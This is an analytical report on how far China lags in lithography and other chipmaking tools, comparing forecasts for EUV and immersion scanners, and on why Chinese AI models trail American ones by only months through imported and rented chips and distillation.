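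Ahn Jin-ho, who specialises in EUV at Hanyang University in South Korea, thinks China may be publicising prototypes partly to persuade Washington that its export controls are pointless. An earlier Chinese machine that used 193 nm light caused a stir, but Ahn said, "I have yet to hear of it being used in mass production". Another Korean professor, Kim Hyung-joon, pointed to pressure on state-funded projects to show results. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, quotes both. Their explanations fit Langdao's exhibit better than the Shenzhen prototype, which the Chinese government tried to keep secret.

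### What UBS meant by 2004

In early September 2026, analysts at the Swiss bank UBS wrote that the Chinese "seem to be at a similar stage to ASML in 2004". News reports have applied the comparison to different things. Tom's Hardware mentioned EUV in its headline, but its article applied the comparison to Chinese lithography in general, arguing that it fits because no Chinese company is demonstrably shipping immersion machines. The year also happens to fit that reading, because ASML shipped its first immersion machine, the XT:1250i, in 2004.

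UBS analysts studied Chinese patents, especially for light sources and lasers, and concluded that China's EUV technology was about as advanced as ASML's had been 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. EUV entered volume production in 2019, so the comparison puts China at about ASML's 2004 level. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *瑞银：中国未来十年料难赶上ASML顶尖光刻技术* describes the reasoning in the same way. UBS thought a viable Chinese alternative to ASML's EUV machines was unlikely within a decade, but it forecast high-volume production of Chinese immersion machines in two to five years.

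Patents are an indirect measure of progress, because a company can patent a design that doesn't work, and a secret project may file few patents or file them under other names. UBS also focused on the light source and laser, while the people behind the Shenzhen prototype consider the optics its main weakness. The estimate could therefore be wrong in either direction. Low and colleagues, working from the Reuters report instead of patents, compare the Shenzhen machine to the demonstration tools ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008.

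### The forecasts side by side

The table converts each statement into calendar years, counting from the date on which it was made.

| Who, and when | Immersion DUV | EUV | What the date refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuliangsheng's reported target, 2025 | 2027 | – | Mass production of a machine for 28 nm chips |
| Chinese government, via Reuters, 2025 | – | 2028 | Working chips from the prototype |
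| People close to the project, via Reuters, 2025 | – | 2030 | Working chips from the prototype |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | by 2030 | by 2030 | Fully domestic DUV machines; "pre-commercial" EUV machines |
| UBS, September 2026 | 2028 to 2031 | after 2036 | High-volume production of immersion machines; a viable alternative to ASML's EUV |
| Low and colleagues, June 2026 | 2032 to 2038 | 2037 to 2044 | Large-scale commercial use, at 7 nm for DUV and 5 nm for EUV |
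| Frank Rohmund of Zeiss, September 2026 | – | about 2041 | Development of EUV machines |

The forecasts for immersion machines differ largely because 28 nm chips are much easier to print than 7 nm chips, which require many exposures that line up almost perfectly. Yuliangsheng's prototype is about as advanced as ASML's 2007 machines, but TSMC began commercial 7 nm production on immersion machines only in 2018. China could therefore be building immersion machines in quantity by 2030, as UBS expects, and still rely on ASML's for Huawei's processors.

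A group of Chinese academics and chip executives has called for a fully domestic 28 nm production line, stable production at 14 nm and a trial 7 nm line, apparently for the five-year plan that ends in 2030. These goals fall between the two forecasts. Low and colleagues think they would be consistent with large-scale use of domestic 7 nm-capable machines in the early 2030s.

For EUV, the 2028 and 2030 dates refer to a first working chip. Patel also forecasts 2030, but for a "pre-commercial" stage, a term Low and colleagues consider too vague because it could describe ASML's EUV machines at any time from 2006 to 2019. All the later dates refer to a finished machine or to large-scale use.

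According to Kyriasoglou and Engle, Rohmund called it a reasonable assumption that China would need 15 years to develop EUV machines. Headlines sometimes shorten this forecast to "15 years behind", which suggests that China has reached a point others reached 15 years ago. Measured that way, the gap in EUV prototypes is longer. UBS's comparison implies 22 years, and Low and colleagues' implies 17 to 19.

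ASML's own figure is harder to interpret. According to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026), ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said on a podcast in November 2026 that without EUV, China's advanced chip technology was still 10 to 15 years behind. That is too large as a measure of the current gap in chips, because SMIC's best process resembles one that TSMC had in volume production in 2020. It makes more sense as a forecast that China will catch up between 2036 and 2041. But ASML's chief executive also said 10 to 15 years in 2024. If that was a forecast too, the catch-up date has moved back two years since then, which suggests the figure is more a rule of thumb than a calculation.

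Fouquet also said that the DUV machines ASML now sells in China use a platform from 2015, and that the company has gone through eight generations of the technology since. The NXT:1980Di, the 2015 model that Low and colleagues describe, can still make 7 nm chips through multiple patterning.

### ASML's timetable as a yardstick

ASML is the only company that has brought EUV lithography to market, so every long-range forecast relies to some extent on its history. ASML shipped its first demonstration machines in 2006 and its first production model in 2017. Chipmakers began using EUV for volume production of 7 nm chips in 2019 and for production of 5 nm chips in 2020.

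Low and colleagues use ASML's history to forecast China's progress in two ways. Their product-level method matches the best Chinese machine to an old ASML machine and adds the time ASML needed to advance from there. If the 2025 Shenzhen prototype is equivalent to an ASML tool from 2006, the method puts commercial 5 nm production in China 14 years later, in 2039. If it is equivalent to one from 2008, the date is 2037. For immersion machines that can make 7 nm chips, the method gives 2033 to 2036.

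Their industry-level method measures how long the whole industry took. EUV needed 23 years, from the formation of an American research consortium in 1997 to 5 nm production in 2020. Counting 23 years from 2015, when Beijing made EUV a goal in its Made in China 2025 plan, gives 2038, and counting from 2021, when Huawei's effort began in earnest, gives 2044. This method is weaker than the product-level one, which starts from a reported machine, because a country gets an earlier forecast just by announcing its plan sooner, whether or not it makes progress. The immersion forecast of 2032 counts from SMEE's founding in 2002, although SMEE's first programme failed to produce a DUV machine.

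The Chinese targets are also compatible with the much later forecasts if China moves at ASML's pace. ASML took 11 years to get from the first test chips in 2008 to volume production in 2019. At that pace, if the Shenzhen project made its first chips on schedule in 2028, volume production would start in 2039. If it made them in 2030, volume production would start in 2041, the year that Rohmund's estimate implies. A first chip in 2028 would therefore be consistent with Rohmund's view.

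Many of those years went into raising the power of the light source. ASML's machines had about 10 watts in 2007 and no more than 11 watts during wafer exposure in 2012. The American company Cymer, which ASML bought in 2013, demonstrated about 40 watts that year. Early models of ASML's production machine had 125 to 150 watts, which Tom's Hardware considers far too little for high-volume manufacturing, and the 250-watt sources arrived in 2018 and 2019. Power hardly changed for five years, then rose more than twentyfold in about seven. A Chinese project could also make little visible progress for years and then improve quickly, so assuming steady progress from the 2025 prototype is a poor way to predict when it will catch up.

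ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025, and 快科技 reports that it expects to deliver about 65 in 2026 and more than 80 in 2027. A Chinese company that builds its first production EUV machine in the late 2030s will still need many more to match the capacity of TSMC alone.

### Why a follower might be faster or slower

Chinese engineers developing EUV machines already know which methods work. ASML tried liquid xenon before it settled on tin droplets for its light source, and China can skip that experiment. Researchers have published work on EUV for decades, and former ASML employees know many of the unpublished details. Beijing has been recruiting chip experts abroad since 2019, with signing bonuses of at least $420,000. Reuters's sources said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML employees. Hackers linked to China have also broken into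 ASML and related institutions more than once.

Money is less of a constraint for China than it was for ASML. ASML's suppliers had to judge whether EUV would ever be profitable, whereas the Chinese government will fund its suppliers regardless. The $48 billion third phase of China's national chip fund names lithography as a target. Low and colleagues think China could want more than 100 EUV machines a year for AI chips, whereas ASML at first sold a few dozen a year, mainly for smartphone chips. They also expect AI systems to speed up the software, simulation and data analysis involved, and treat this as a large source of uncertainty. Tsinghua researchers are working on a particle accelerator that would produce EUV light without a tin source, but it is at an early stage.

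China's difficulty getting parts for EUV machines is the biggest reason to expect slower progress. ASML's contracts bar its main suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. Zeiss makes the optics in a subsidiary that is 24.9% owned by ASML and works exclusively with ASML on EUV. Salvaged components can keep one prototype running, but a production line needs new mirrors every month. Zeiss and the German laser maker Trumpf were already world leaders in their fields when they started working on EUV, while many Chinese suppliers grew out of university laboratories. Even for DUV, Chinese firms supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive coatings, and they have barely begun research on coatings for EUV.

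ASML also had better partners than Chinese scanner makers have. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in the company before EUV made money, and TSMC's engineers ran wafers through early machines and reported what went wrong. Chinese chipmakers have been less willing to try domestic scanners. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to use one in its factory, and a chipmaker that can still buy from ASML gets better yields by doing so. SMIC's yields on advanced chips are already low, so its engineers may find it hard to tell whether a fault comes from the scanner or from another step.

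Export controls cut China off from parts, but they also give SMIC a reason to accept worse machines. TNW argues that if UBS is right about immersion machines, Dutch export licences for them will lose much of their effect within about five years, long before China has an EUV machine. That depends on Chinese immersion machines being good enough for the work SMIC now does on ASML's, which Low and colleagues expect to take until the 2030s.

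### Who has a stake in the answer

ASML, Zeiss and UBS all have money at stake in what people believe about Chinese lithography. China should provide about 20% of ASML's systems revenue in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026). ASML's CEO, Fouquet, told investors that October that the likelihood of a major Chinese competitor was still "pretty low". A month earlier, when governments were weighing tighter controls, he told the Financial Times that restricting China too much creates desperation and could create a competitor, as Berliner Zeitung's *USA sperren ASML-Technologie für China* reported. The statements are compatible, because the second is about what would happen if controls tightened. The first reassures shareholders that ASML has a long lead, and the second is an argument for letting it keep selling to China.

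Rohmund is in much the same position, since Zeiss is ASML's exclusive supplier of EUV optics and opposes wider controls. UBS recommends ASML's shares, with a price target of €1,600, according to *Are ASML capacity fears overdone?*. A long Chinese delay supports that recommendation. On the Chinese side, Langdao raised money from investors in January and July 2026 and told visitors to the Shanghai fair that it wanted to show that a Chinese team was working on EUV. Its forecast of three to five years for a low-power source is modest for a company seeking funds, which makes the forecast more believable.

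The AI Futures Project has no obvious commercial stake in lithography, and its range for EUV, 2037 to 2044, overlaps with those of ASML and Zeiss. This is some evidence that commercial interest has not badly distorted the companies' figures, but it isn't independent confirmation, because all three draw on the same single example of a company that succeeded. The estimate from inside the Shenzhen project is the least exposed to that problem. People there had reason to be proud of their machine, but they expected its first working chips two years later than the government did.

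## Other chipmaking tools, and whether five years is the right figure

Lithography is China's weakest class of chipmaking equipment, so the overall gap could be as small as five years only if it is smaller for other tools. Making an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps, according to *China narrows semiconductor equipment gap* (ECNS, 2026), a Chinese state news report, and most of them do not use a lithography scanner.

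### What the other machines do

A factory builds a chip in layers, and most layers go through a similar sequence of machines. Deposition machines lay down films of metal, insulator or semiconductor. A coater spreads light-sensitive resist over the film and usually also develops it after the scanner has exposed it. Etching machines then cut the pattern into the film, usually with plasma, a gas of charged particles. Other machines strip off the remaining resist and wash away stray particles. For the layers that hold the transistors, an ion implanter fires charged atoms of elements such as boron into the silicon to change how it conducts. A polishing machine flattens the surface so that the next layer prints in focus. Along the way, inspection machines look for defects, and measuring machines check widths, thicknesses and alignment.

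Deposition and etching machines matter more in China than elsewhere, because SMIC's multiple patterning needs extra rounds of both.

The figures below are Chinese firms' shares of China's chipmaking equipment market in 2025. They come from *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026*, a study by the French market research firm Yole Group.

| Class | Main foreign makers | Main Chinese makers | Most advanced reported use of Chinese tools in production | Chinese share in China, 2025 |
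|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | AMEC, Naura | 14 nm processors (2025); memory at YMTC and CXMT | over 30% |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International | Naura, Piotech, AMEC | 28 nm processors (2025); memory at YMTC | over 30% |
| Cleaning | Screen, Tokyo Electron, Lam Research | ACM Research, Naura | 28 nm (ordered by January 2026) | over 30%, counted with etching |
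| Polishing | Applied Materials, Ebara | Hwatsing | SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC and CXMT (2024), process not given | over 30% |
| Ion implantation | Applied Materials, Axcelis, Sumitomo | Kingstone, CETC | no process reported | about 12% |
| Resist coating | Tokyo Electron, Screen | Kingsemi | 28 nm and older | about 12% |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Hitachi High-Tech, Applied Materials | Skyverse, Jingce | no process reported | about 12% |

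Among Chinese chipmaking tools, etching machines have advanced furthest. In December 2025 Reuters reported, in an article reposted on SoylentNews, that Naura had recently deployed its etching tools successfully at 14 nm and was testing them on SMIC's 7 nm line. AMEC says TSMC's supply chain uses its etching technology down to 5 nm and 3 nm. TSMC has not confirmed how much it uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking*. Even if AMEC is right, a few of its machines beside many foreign ones at TSMC would not show that a factory could rely on Chinese etchers for every layer.

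The memory makers YMTC and CXMT are better evidence. The United States cut YMTC off from American tools in 2022 and CXMT in January 2025, and both now use AMEC's etchers in high-volume production, according to *Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, 2026), an essay critical of the export controls. AMEC had more than 5,000 etching chambers installed at the end of 2024, and Naura says it has 3,000.

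China's position in deposition varies by technique. CNews's *Китай резко ускорил импортозамещение «железа» для выпуска чипов* (2026), which summarises TrendForce, reports that Naura supplied more than 60% of the diffusion and oxidation furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines, and that Piotech helped double the domestic share of one type of film machine at YMTC from 15% to 30%. The most advanced transistors need atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time. CSET's *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive* (2025) found that Chinese firms had less than 1% of the world market for those machines in 2024. AMEC's chief executive, Gerald Yin, said in May 2025 that the company would soon finish developing more than 20 types of film equipment that foreign governments restrict, and nearly 40 by 2029.

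### What the market shares measure

Chinese toolmakers supplied about 35% of the tools installed in Chinese chip factories in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier, according to Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. Their share by value was only 23%. 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, takes the 35% and 23% figures from the Chinese research firm Ijiwei and says they differ because factories have started with the machines that are easiest to develop, while expensive ones such as scanners still come from abroad.

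This reading treats the 35% as a share of all the machines in Chinese factories, which is hard to reconcile with a ten-point rise in one year. If the machines added in 2025 made up a fifth of the total, Chinese firms would have had to supply three-quarters of them to lift the overall share from 25% to 35%. Since Chinese firms received only 23% of the spending, the average foreign machine would then have cost ten times as much as the average Chinese one. If the 35% covers only machines installed during 2025, the average foreign machine cost 1.8 times as much, which is far more plausible.

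Estimates for individual classes differ even more. CNews gives Chinese firms 25% of measuring tools and 18% of lithography tools, while Yole Group gives them about 12% and under 5%. The CNews figures appear to count machines in use, which would give a cheap Chinese scanner for chip packaging the same weight as an immersion machine from ASML. China's lithography firms concentrate on the packaging market. Ijiwei puts the Chinese share of etching tools at 50 to 60%, but only for older processes, and the share of deposition tools at 20 to 30%.

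Chinese firms had 12.6% of the world market for polishing tools in 2025, 10.2% for etching and cleaning, 9.8% for deposition and 0.2% for lithography, according to *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026). China accounted for 30 to 34% of the revenue of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in their 2025 financial years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*. If China is about a third of the world market, firms that sold only in China and held 30% of that market would have about 10% of the world market. The CSET and Yole figures therefore agree well.

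A widely reported ranking is less reliable. ECNS cites the Japanese research firm Global Net, which put Naura fifth in the world by sales in 2025, behind ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron but ahead of KLA. But KLA's $4.01 billion of sales in China were 33% of its revenue, which implies a total of about $12 billion, and brokers expected Naura to report $6.7 to $7.5 billion. The ranking either uses a narrow definition of equipment or is wrong.

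Market share is also a poor measure of a tool's quality. CSET calls it a lagging indicator that should not be used to judge specific capabilities. It is especially hard to interpret in China, where customers may buy a domestic machine because Washington has blocked the foreign one or because Beijing has told them to.

### The parts inside the tools

Toolmakers assemble their machines largely from other companies' parts. An etching machine needs pumps to create a vacuum, valves to seal the chamber, robots to move the wafers and controllers to meter the gases. It also needs a chuck that holds the wafer by static electricity and a power supply that drives the plasma. Inspection machines need precise lenses, and many use lasers. Control electronics coordinate these parts and correct small deviations while the machine runs.

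Chinese suppliers now make many of these parts. In 2024 Yole Group's *Revolutionizing China's semiconductor supply chain* expected price competition to spread to pumps, robots and exhaust-gas treatment equipment. It expected foreign suppliers to keep a solid position in parts that sit close to the wafer, such as valves from Switzerland's VAT, sensors from Switzerland's Inficon and gas controllers from Japan's Horiba. Two years later, industry sources cited in index.vn's *China's imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia* said that nearly every kind of tool, material and component had a Chinese version, though not yet one as durable and reliable as the foreign original.

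The foreign share of a typical Chinese machine is hard to establish. 3DTested's *China injects tens of billions of dollars in chipmaking tools* reports only that many contain Western components. The immersion scanner on trial at SMIC reportedly has a laser and wafer stage from Chinese firms, but American Affairs considers its quoted percentage of local content impossible to verify and dependent on how local content is defined.

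In every market share above, a Chinese etching machine with Swiss valves counts as Chinese. A source in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* says toolmakers on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist, cannot buy American parts but can get substitutes for many of them from Europe and Japan. McGuire (2025) told a House hearing that the Netherlands and Japan had not matched American controls, so advanced Chinese factories could still get allied tools, components and servicing. A month earlier, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, had called for country-wide bans and licences that cover components and consumables too.

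By July 2026 the United States was trying to extend its controls to maintenance and parts, but the MATCH Act, a bill meant to align its allies' controls with its own, had not become law, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026). If the allies agreed to block parts, Chinese toolmakers could lose output even in the types of tool where they now do well. The domestic share would then, at least for a time, overstate what China could build by itself.

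### Why a working tool is not yet a production tool

A toolmaker can demonstrate a machine by processing one good wafer, but a chip factory needs a large number of good wafers every month. That number depends on the machine's speed (throughput) and the share of time it is available to work (uptime). Suppose a foreign etcher handles 100 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, while a Chinese one handles 60 and runs 70% of the time. In a 30-day month, the foreign machine processes about 65,000 wafers and the Chinese one about 30,000. Even if the Chinese machine etched just as precisely, the factory would need about two of them to replace each foreign one, plus extra floor space and staff.

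Consistency is harder to achieve. A large factory may run dozens of copies of the same machine, each with several chambers, and a recipe has to give the same result in all of them. Small differences add up over a thousand steps. If each step spoils one chip in 10,000, about 90% of the chips survive. If 100 of those steps move to machines that spoil one chip in 1,000, only about 83% do.

Many faults appear only after a tool has processed thousands of wafers, as particles build up or chamber parts wear and the process drifts. A new etching or deposition tool therefore takes 18 to 24 months to go from installation to approved production on an advanced line, according to Tom's Hardware. Yin says that new machines from even the largest foreign vendors need two to three years of tuning when a leading factory first adopts them.

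Factories can also lose the use of tools they already own. SMIC reportedly has foreign machines standing idle because sanctioned suppliers no longer provide spare parts and repairs on normal terms, and it lost yield in 2025 through problems with maintaining and validating equipment. A factory in that position may be better off with a slower Chinese machine that comes with an engineer to service it.

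### The 2026 drive to use domestic tools

For years Chinese toolmakers struggled to get the production time they needed. A former Naura employee told Reuters that factories such as SMIC preferred American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" until export controls left them no choice. Three people told Reuters that the government now also requires chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity to prove that at least half their equipment will be Chinese, a rule it has not published. American Affairs describes the rule as guidance aimed mainly at older processes, with a good deal of leeway for advanced ones.

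On 17 May 2026 Yin and Richard Chang, the founder of SMIC, appeared together on state television to urge Chinese chipmakers to test more domestic tools on working production lines. Chang argued that the tools cannot improve without such trials, and suggested starting with batches of up to 100 wafers to limit the risk. Yin complained that customers still chose foreign tools out of habit. Days earlier, Chinese industry figures had told the newspaper Securities Times that the next three to five years would determine whether domestic tools could move from working prototypes to machines with the yield, speed and uptime needed for volume manufacturing. This implies that much of the equipment had not yet reached that standard, despite a year of record sales.

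YMTC is the most advanced customer in this effort. Its third factory in Wuhan reportedly uses more than 50% domestic tools, and American Affairs reported early in 2026 that the factory would use only domestic tools. By November the target was 70%, and YMTC still depended on foreign tools for its advanced flash memory, according to Li (2026), in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*. The later, lower figure is easier to believe.

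The drive has brought Chinese toolmakers sales but not much profit. Nine of the ten listed companies grew their revenue by 13.9 to 49.1% in the first half of 2026, but most gross margins did not keep up, according to *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026). ACM Research's gross margin had already fallen from 50.1% to 44.4% in 2025. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, blames a price war among Chinese firms competing for orders that once went to foreign companies. Piotech's profit fell 27% in the first half of 2025 as it paid for new products that customers were still validating, so the cost of getting tools into production lines also cuts into profits.

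### Is five years right?

A Chinese toolmaker's lag can be estimated as the time since the leaders' machines first did in volume what its machines do now. Factories outside China started volume production at 14 to 16 nm in about 2014 and 2015, so Naura's etchers, deployed at 14 nm in 2025, were about ten years behind. If Naura's trial at 7 nm succeeds in the usual 18 to 24 months, Naura will reach that process in 2027, nine years after TSMC. But these gaps partly reflect how long SMIC preferred foreign suppliers. If AMEC does supply TSMC at 5 nm and 3 nm, it has little or no lag on the steps its machines perform there.

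The estimate from memory chips falls between the two. People familiar with CXMT put its high-bandwidth memory three to five years behind SK Hynix's, and CXMT now goes to Chinese and other non-American suppliers for new tools of the kinds American firms make. It also uses Japanese machines and older American ones, so its lag is only indirect evidence about AMEC and Naura. Still, five years is a fair guess for etching, cleaning and the common types of deposition, though the gap could plausibly be several years shorter or longer.

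Five years is probably too long an estimate for simpler machines. China tied with Japan for the largest share of the world market for tools that strip off resist in 2024, at 35% each, although much of China's share belongs to Mattson, an American company that a Beijing investor bought in 2016. Polishing is also less complex than most other steps, and Hwatsing raised China's share of the world market for polishing tools from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023.

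The US lead is probably longer than five years in inspection and measurement, ion implantation and atomic layer deposition. The evidence is China's heavy dependence on imports, which can't be converted into a number of years. According to Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*, Chinese tools are rapidly replacing foreign ones in etching, deposition and polishing, while progress is only steady in inspection, measurement and ion implantation.

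Five years greatly understates China's lag in lithography. The best Chinese immersion machine resembles an ASML model from 2007 or 2008, and estimates of the lag in EUV prototypes run from 17 to 22 years. EUV also requires other machines that China lacks, such as the electron-beam writers that draw the patterns on EUV masks. The leading suppliers of these writers are Intel's subsidiary IMS in Austria and NuFlare in Japan, and American Affairs found no Chinese supplier with a comparable machine proven in production. China would also need EUV mask blanks with almost no defects, and tools to inspect them.

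Five years is therefore a reasonable estimate of China's lag in etching tools but a poor one for its chipmaking equipment as a whole. The difference may not show in SMIC's chips as long as the company has imported lithography scanners. This is one way to understand the argument in the title of Yu (2026), *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*.

A toolmaker five years behind would have to improve twice as fast as the leader to catch up in five years, and Chinese companies do not promise to do so. Yin said in May 2025 that AMEC's products covered 30% of the categories of chipmaking equipment, and that it aimed, with partners, to cover 60% of the high-end categories in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Even then, a product in a category may still be worse than the best foreign one. Huawei's founder has set a goal of about 70% self-sufficiency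 by 2028, which also concerns how much China makes for itself, not whether its tools match the best. The three to five years in Securities Times are the time allowed for domestic tools to be proven in production, as the leaders' tools were long ago.

### How earlier forecasts have held up

In January 2024 Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive of Intel, said at Davos that China was ten years behind in chipmaking and that export controls made this "a sustainable 10-year gap". Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO Gelsinger says China is ten years behind in chipmaking capabilities* noted that SMIC's 7 nm process was about five and a half years behind TSMC's. The measured lag was still about five years at the end of 2025, so ten years was too high a figure for SMIC.

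Gelsinger was more accurate in saying that the controls would hold China at 10 to 7 nm. Almost three years later, SMIC's best process is still in that range, and its planned N+4 will test the prediction. He reasoned that no country could replace Zeiss mirrors, ASML machines, Japanese chemicals and Intel's mask technology all at once. SMIC has not had to, because it still uses imported machines. The forecasts for EUV suggest that China could need more than ten years if it had to work alone.

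In a more careful assessment in 2021, CSET judged that, despite the weaknesses it found, catching up was "not impossible" for a country with China's resources. Much would depend on foreign components, subsidies, copied designs, experienced engineers and chipmakers willing to refine new tools with their makers. Since then China has stayed weak in its weakest classes of tool but advanced quickly in others. Its share of world sales of etching and cleaning tools rose from under 3% in 2019 to 10.2% in 2025, and its share of deposition tools rose from 2% to 9.8%, while its share of lithography tools remained close to zero. A 2022 CSET study of offshoring listed the ten largest toolmakers, of which four were American, four Japanese and two Dutch.

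Western commentators had long assumed a head start of 10 to 20 years over China, according to Yole Group's *China cracking global market for chip making equipment*, which compares the rise of Chinese toolmakers to that of China's solar industry. That assumption has proved wrong for etching and most deposition, but ASML and Zeiss still say it holds for lithography.

China's chipmaking tool industry has both beaten and missed its targets. It aimed for a 30% share for domestic tools in 2025 and reached 35%. SMEE was due to finish a 28 nm immersion scanner in late 2022, but according to American Affairs the first one reached SMIC about three years late.

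Cooperation with chipmakers has changed the most of CSET's five conditions, and American policy played a large part in that. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls clearly sped up the move to domestic equipment, although CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* stresses that Beijing's ambition to replace foreign tools is much older than the controls. CSET had recommended controls on both advanced tools and the components for making them. Washington and its allies restricted many of the tools, which pushed SMIC and YMTC towards Naura and AMEC, but Chinese toolmakers could still buy many of the components in Europe and Japan.

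## Why models are months apart when chips and tools are years apart

At the end of 2026, Huawei's best chip for training AI does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of an Nvidia chip from 2022. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, depends on Dutch scanners that no Chinese company can yet replace. Yet by Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average. If the models relied entirely on Chinese chips made with Chinese tools, they would probably be years behind too.

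Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones partly because Chinese developers use American chips and learn from American models. The field also moves fast, so a large difference in compute produces only a short lead. Restrictions on chipmaking tools take years to affect models.

### American chips in Chinese hands

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on the risks of AI, expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. In testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution cited a figure from the research firm IDC that Chinese chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025. The two numbers are roughly consistent, since Chinese chips are slower on average and the market figure leaves out chips rented abroad. Huawei's lag behind Nvidia therefore directly affects only a minority of the computing power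 that Chinese developers use.

Chinese firms buy some of their American chips legally. After Washington allowed sales of the H200 in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect the domestic chip industry. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Ostrovsky that Beijing also has an incentive to make Washington think China doesn't need American chips. Instead of the H200, Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 and used them for AI. These cards are normally sold for gaming and design, and they fall just under the export limits.

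Others are smuggled in. One network replaced the Nvidia labels on top AI chips with those of an invented brand and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. That is a small part of the trade. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* put the value of banned chips that entered China between April and July 2025 at $1 billion. Pressure on third countries can work. When Washington threatened to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

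Renting is the largest channel through which Chinese companies get access to restricted chips, according to 80,000 Hours. The rules restricted sales to Chinese companies but did not stop them from using the same chips in foreign data centres. Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs a cluster in Norway. Most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. A trained model is a file, so they did not need to bring any restricted chips into China.

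The Commerce Department's remote-access rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Ahmed writes that rentals tightened in the autumn and some data-centre capacity in Asia stood idle, and cites Reuters on delays to Zhipu AI's releases. The delays may have had other causes, but if lost rentals contributed, this control affected a model developer within months. The White House says that Moonshot used banned chips in Thailand for Kimi K3, a claim McGuire discussed in the Council on Foreign Relations interview.

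Even with imports, China is short of chips, and the shortage is most visible in serving models to users, which benchmarks do not measure. Developers train a model once, but they need chips every time someone uses it. Days after launching Kimi K2 in July 2025, Moonshot acknowledged users' complaints that the model was "SLOOOOOOOOOOOOW", and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a launch to avoid the same problem. Publishing the weights helps, because hosting companies abroad can then run the model on their own chips. A year after K2, following the release of Kimi K3, NDTV reported that Moonshot was planning separate memberships for coding and general use to manage its computing resources.

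### Following costs less than leading

A lab a few months behind can train on the answers of the leader's models, read about the leader's methods and buy training data after the price has fallen. In a December 2026 essay on what would happen if the United States slowed down, ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind one another.

Most of the dispute concerns distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. CNAS (2026) points out that companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller or more specialised versions. American companies object when a competitor distils their models, which breaks their terms of service.

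Distillation has become more valuable as the leaders have come to rely on reinforcement learning. A developer sets a model a problem whose answer a computer can check, lets it make many attempts and rewards the successful ones. The developer pays for the failed attempts too, while a competitor who collects only the good answers does not. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms now devote more than half their computing resources to reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. It also cites a study in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model.

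In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Helen Toner (2026), a technology policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee. OpenAI and Google made less detailed disclosures. By September Anthropic had reported more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms over five months, 151 million of them from Alibaba. Anthropic decides which traffic counts as distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, and has a commercial interest in stopping the practice. Even so, the volumes are large compared with what distillation needs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or pieces of words, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1.

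Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model and acquiring banned Nvidia chips. Beijing rejects the accusations. In late July it denounced American "hegemony" in AI, accused American firms of copying Chinese models and threatened trade retaliation, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026). Ahmed reports that the laboratories also deny the accusations. A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai criticises Anthropic's announcement for treating the matter as a national security issue and linking it to the case for chip controls.

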